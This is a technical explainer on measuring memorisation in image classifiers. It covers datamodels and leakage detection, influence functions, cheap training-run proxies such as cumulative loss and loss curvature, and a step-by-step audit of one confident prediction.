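A datamodel shows which test images a training image affects, which a memorisation score does not. The training images it weights most heavily for a test image tend to resemble that image. Ilyas and colleagues used this to look for train-test leakage in CIFAR-10. They showed nine paid annotators each test image beside the ten training images with the largest weights, and asked them to mark any that clearly came from the same scene. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the annotators marked the same training image.

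The 10% is a little more than Recht and colleagues' 8% and over three times Barz and Denzler's 2.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from the criterion, since two photographs can show the same scene without being versions of one camera shot. The 10% also doesn't measure what share of correct answers depend on leaked images, because a training image can be among the ten with the largest weights and still make little difference to the prediction.

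Ilyas and colleagues checked the method more objectively on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images with categories such as "port" and "arena". Each image comes with its coordinates, so a training image taken very close to a test image probably shows the same place. About 20% of the test images were within a quarter of a mile of a training image, even though the collection's makers had already removed duplicates. The researchers counted how often the nearby training image was among the ten with the largest weights. Datamodels consistently found more of these images than a search for the nearest neighbours in a network's features. Comparing features may have worked less well because a place can look quite different from one season to the next. However, the datamodels required 150,000 networks, compared with one for the neighbour search.

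The size of the random subsets affects which copies a datamodel can detect, because the effect of one copy is hidden when others are in the same subset. Suppose a test image has ten copies in the training set. With half-size subsets, only one network in 512 is trained without any of the other nine, so each copy seems to have almost no effect. With 10% subsets, 39% of networks are trained without the other nine, and every copy can receive a noticeable weight.

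Small subsets are less effective for finding a single near-copy. With 10% subsets, nine in ten networks train without the near-copy, and each CIFAR-10 network has only 5,000 images to learn from. The effect of one picture is also hard to isolate because the margin on the test image varies for many other reasons. If the test image shows a bobsled, for example, the margin varies with the number of ordinary bobsled images in the subset. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets, compared with 300,000 on 50% subsets. Each subset size reveals copies that the other misses, so a thorough search would use both.

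### Shortcuts that start from a finished network

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how much the penalty on a test image would rise if a training image were missing:

$$\text{estimated rise} = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{train}})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the penalty on one image responds to small changes in the weights, $H$ measures the curvature of the total penalty with respect to the weights, and $n$ is the number of training images. The estimate is large when weight changes that reduce the penalty on the training image also reduce it on the test image.

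Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the highest and lowest estimates often did not resemble the test image. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, where leaving out one image would change the weights only slightly. Deep networks don't fit these assumptions well. High confidence probably makes the estimates less reliable too. When a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label of both a memorised image and its near-copy, both gradients are close to zero, so the estimate can be tiny even when the network would label the near-copy differently if it had not been trained on the memorised image.

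In 2020, Feldman and Zhang tested a shortcut that retrained only a network's last layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks, but it found only 38 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

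Retraining only the last layer failed as a shortcut because the rest of the network had already trained on every image. The network had learned to represent a memorised photograph much like other members of its class, so even a last layer that had never trained on the photograph could classify it correctly. Networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data averaged 72.3% on the test set, but the retrained last layers reached 75.8%, almost the same as the network trained on everything. To test whether a classifier must train on an image to classify it correctly, researchers have to exclude that image from the training of the whole network.

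Retraining is rarely possible for large public models that turn images into descriptions without learning classes. Another approach, the déjà vu test, gives the model only the background of a training photograph and checks whether the resulting description reveals what object was in the foreground. Some objects can be guessed from the background alone, as a bobsled can from an ice track, so the original test required training a second model to estimate how much could be guessed without memorising the photograph. In 2024, *Measuring Dejavu Memorization Efficiently* proposed simpler ways to make that estimate without a second model.

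### Clues from a single training run

Networks tend to learn typical images early in training and memorised ones late, so a record of a network's answers during training can help tell them apart. Suppose a network makes twelve passes through the training set and gets the overhead bobsled wrong after passes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, but right after the others. It first gets the picture right after pass 4, and always gets it right from pass 10 onwards. It also forgets the picture twice, meaning that a correct answer becomes wrong. Any of these numbers can serve as a measure of difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that measures of learning speed correlated well with the consistency score, but two measures of how close an image's pixels were to those of other images had correlations between −0.10 and 0.12.

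Second-split forgetting divides the training set in half. The network trains on one half and then on the other, and each image from the first half is scored by how long the network takes to misclassify it during the second stage. Swapping the halves gives scores for the remaining images. If the network relies on features that also appear in the second half, it should keep classifying the image correctly. But a near-copy of a memorised image in the second half would have the same effect.

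Variance of gradients, which Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker proposed in 2020, measures how much each pixel's effect on the score for the correct class varies across several points in training, averaged over the pixels. A high value means that the network kept changing which parts of the picture it used.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* estimates loss curvature as

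$$\text{Curv}(x)=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{\partial\big(L_t(x+hv_i)-L_t(x)\big)}{\partial x}\right\|^2$$

where $L_t$ is the penalty after pass $t$, $v_i$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and $h$ is a very small number. In words, one changes every pixel slightly at random, measures how much the gradient of the penalty changes, and averages the result over $n$ patterns and all $T$ passes. The average over passes is essential. On CIFAR-100, cosine similarity with the memorisation scores (1 would mean the two sets of scores were proportional) was 0.82 for this measure but only 0.17 for an earlier version that measured curvature once, at the end of training.

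Ranking images by curvature revealed duplicates with conflicting labels that the memorisation scores had missed. When the researchers trained without weight decay, a technique that keeps the weights small, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were such duplicates, including one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". In ImageNet, such duplicates made up 45 of the top 100. The researchers suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorise these images fully.

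The memorisation score would probably rank near-duplicates with conflicting labels too low, because a network can't give the same picture two labels. Suppose one copy is labelled "girl" and the other has a different label, and networks that train on both copies or neither answer "girl" half the time. If each network trains on a random 70% of the images, those that train on the "girl" copy get it right 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 65% of the time. The others get it right 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.50, which is well below the scores near 1 at the top of the list.

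The newest measures are even simpler. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an image's penalty over the whole of training:

$$\text{CSL}(x_i)=\sum_{t}\ell_t(x_i)$$

An easy picture might have penalties of 2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 at four points in training, and a hard one 4, 3, 2 and 0.1. Both end at 0.1, but the sums are 2.5 and 9.1. Training already computes these penalties, so the measure adds almost no computation. Fazla and Hashemi use the average penalty over the training passes as a substitute for the memorisation score.

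Ravikumar and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions about training, that the average cumulative loss of a group of images sets an upper limit on the group's average memorisation score, so a group with low losses cannot have a high average score. A group with high losses may still have a low average score. The theorem applies only to groups, not to individual images.

*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with its gradient with respect to the pixels. These gradients rise, peak and decline during training, and the overall size of the weights shows when to stop measuring. Stopping early makes the method about ten times faster than cumulative loss and 140 times faster than curvature. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies curvature to image generators.

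### Where the cheap measures fail

Most of these measures are poor at finding ordinary near-duplicates. If two copies have the same label, the network trains on the picture twice as often and learns it sooner, so each copy looks easy. According to the curvature study, its method misses many duplicates for this reason, but networks are unlikely to memorise them. The claim about memorisation is true when it is tested by removing one copy at a time, but the network may still depend on the copies as a group.

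In 2025, Ravikumar and colleagues planted 250 duplicates in CIFAR-100 and ranked the images by several measures. Cumulative loss ranked a randomly chosen duplicate above a randomly chosen other image 98.9% of the time, compared with 96.4% for curvature and 79.4% for second-split forgetting. The duplicates presumably had conflicting labels, since duplicates with matching labels should have had lower losses than other images.

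Measures that take little compute are also worse at reproducing the memorisation score than they appear from the usual figures. Papers often report cosine similarity, which is a less strict test than ordinary correlation because it can be high for any two lists of positive numbers. The 5,000 most memorised images in CIFAR-100 all have high memorisation scores, so even a measure that gave every image the same positive value would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those scores.

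| Correlation with the memorisation score, 2025 | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Number of times forgotten | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

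Cumulative loss did best in every column, but among the most memorised images its correlations were only 0.40 and 0.21. These are too low for ranking the images that matter most, even though correlations usually shrink when the scores cover a narrow range.

Which measure performs better also depends on the experiment. In the curvature study, with 1% of CIFAR-100's labels randomly changed, second-split forgetting ranked a wrongly labelled image above a correctly labelled one 94.8% of the time, and curvature did so 90.9% of the time. In Ravikumar and colleagues' version of the test, the figures were 89.2% for second-split forgetting and 98.6% for curvature. Differences in how the networks were trained are a likely cause.

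In 2023, Lukasik and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, training 400 copies of each on random 70% subsets of the data. On CIFAR-100, the average memorisation score rose with depth up to a 20-layer network and then fell slightly. By that point the networks fitted nearly all their training images, and deeper ones mainly got better at images they had not trained on. As networks got larger, however, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the average does not show.

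If changes of less than 0.1 are ignored, the score stayed roughly the same across the network sizes for about 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. It rose for 30%, fell for 11%, and rose and then fell for 19%. Images with rising scores were often mislabelled or showed more than one thing, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. Whether a network has memorised an image therefore depends partly on the network's size.

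The split did not appear in prediction depth or in the average probability of the correct class during training, although both correlate well with scores from retraining. The average probability formed a single peak, with most images near the top. Without a split to separate memorised images from the rest, the cutoff is arbitrary. Ravikumar and colleagues say that cumulative loss captures the split, but the graphs they cite show learning time, and their graphs of cumulative loss show a long tail.

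The same study looked at distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a larger network's scores instead of the original labels. Distillation lowered memorisation and improved accuracy on new images. In one comparison, 97% of the images whose memorisation fell were ones that larger networks memorise more. Distillation seems mainly to stop small networks from memorising ambiguous and wrongly labelled pictures, which would explain why accuracy improves.

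Becker and colleagues' random tags can't replace the memorisation score either, because they don't show whether any prediction depends on a memorised image. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) shows that people can deliberately inflate memorisation scores.

### Auditing one confident prediction

Checking one prediction takes much less work than scoring a whole collection. Suppose a classifier labels the second overhead photograph "bobsled" with confidence 0.97, and we have its training set. An audit could go as follows:

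1. Search the training set for the photograph's nearest neighbours, using features from the classifier and from at least one network that never trained on this collection. Include every class, because a copy may have a different label.
2. Inspect about 30 of the closest pictures from each search. Sort them into near-duplicates, other photographs from the same session, separate photographs of the same rare kind, and unrelated pictures.
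3. Remove all the near-duplicates and same-session photographs together, since copies mask one another, and train 20 networks from scratch. For comparison, train 20 on the full training set and 20 on a training set that lacks the same number of randomly chosen bobsleds.
4. Train another 200 networks on random halves of the training set without the copies, and estimate the influence of each remaining picture on the list.
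5. For each group of networks, record how often the answer is "bobsled" and the average probability of that class.

Step 4 needs a short list of candidates. With 200 networks, the random error in an influence estimate is about 0.07, so an influence of 0.3 stands out among 30 pictures, but chance alone would produce a few estimates of that size in a search of 50,000.

With networks as small as those Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the training would take about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. An ImageNet network takes about two days to train on a machine with eight graphics processors, so an auditor might have to train just a few networks per group and skip step 4.

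Suppose 19 of the 20 networks trained on the full set classify the image as "bobsled", with an average probability of 0.93. When the copies are removed from the training set, only 5 of the 20 do, and the average probability is 0.30. If removing random bobsled images instead makes no difference, the copies caused the confident prediction, and the original 0.97 is no evidence that the classifier can recognise another bobsled from above. If doing so lowers the results just as much, the class may simply have too few images, and the audit can't show whether copying caused the drop.

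In another case, 18 of the 20 networks might still predict "bobsled" after the copies are removed, but with an average probability of 0.60. These networks can evidently classify the photograph without the copies, which mainly raised their confidence. Their confidence on similar new photographs should then be closer to 0.60 than to 0.97.

The networks might also switch to "canoe" and give it a probability of 0.90. This would mean that the near-copy had corrected the mistake for this picture only, and new photographs of the same kind would probably get confident wrong answers. If the networks instead gave several different answers with low confidence, the photograph would be ambiguous, and the low confidence would give users some warning about others like it.

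If removing the copies changes neither the answer nor its probability, the classifier did not need them, and step 4 shows what else it might depend on. For example, if networks are right 90% of the time when trained with an overhead photograph of a different sled, and 50% of the time when trained without it, they have generalised from a memorised example, as the long-tail theory predicts. If no picture on the list has a clear influence, the answer probably depends on something many training images share, such as the shape of the sled or the ice track around it.
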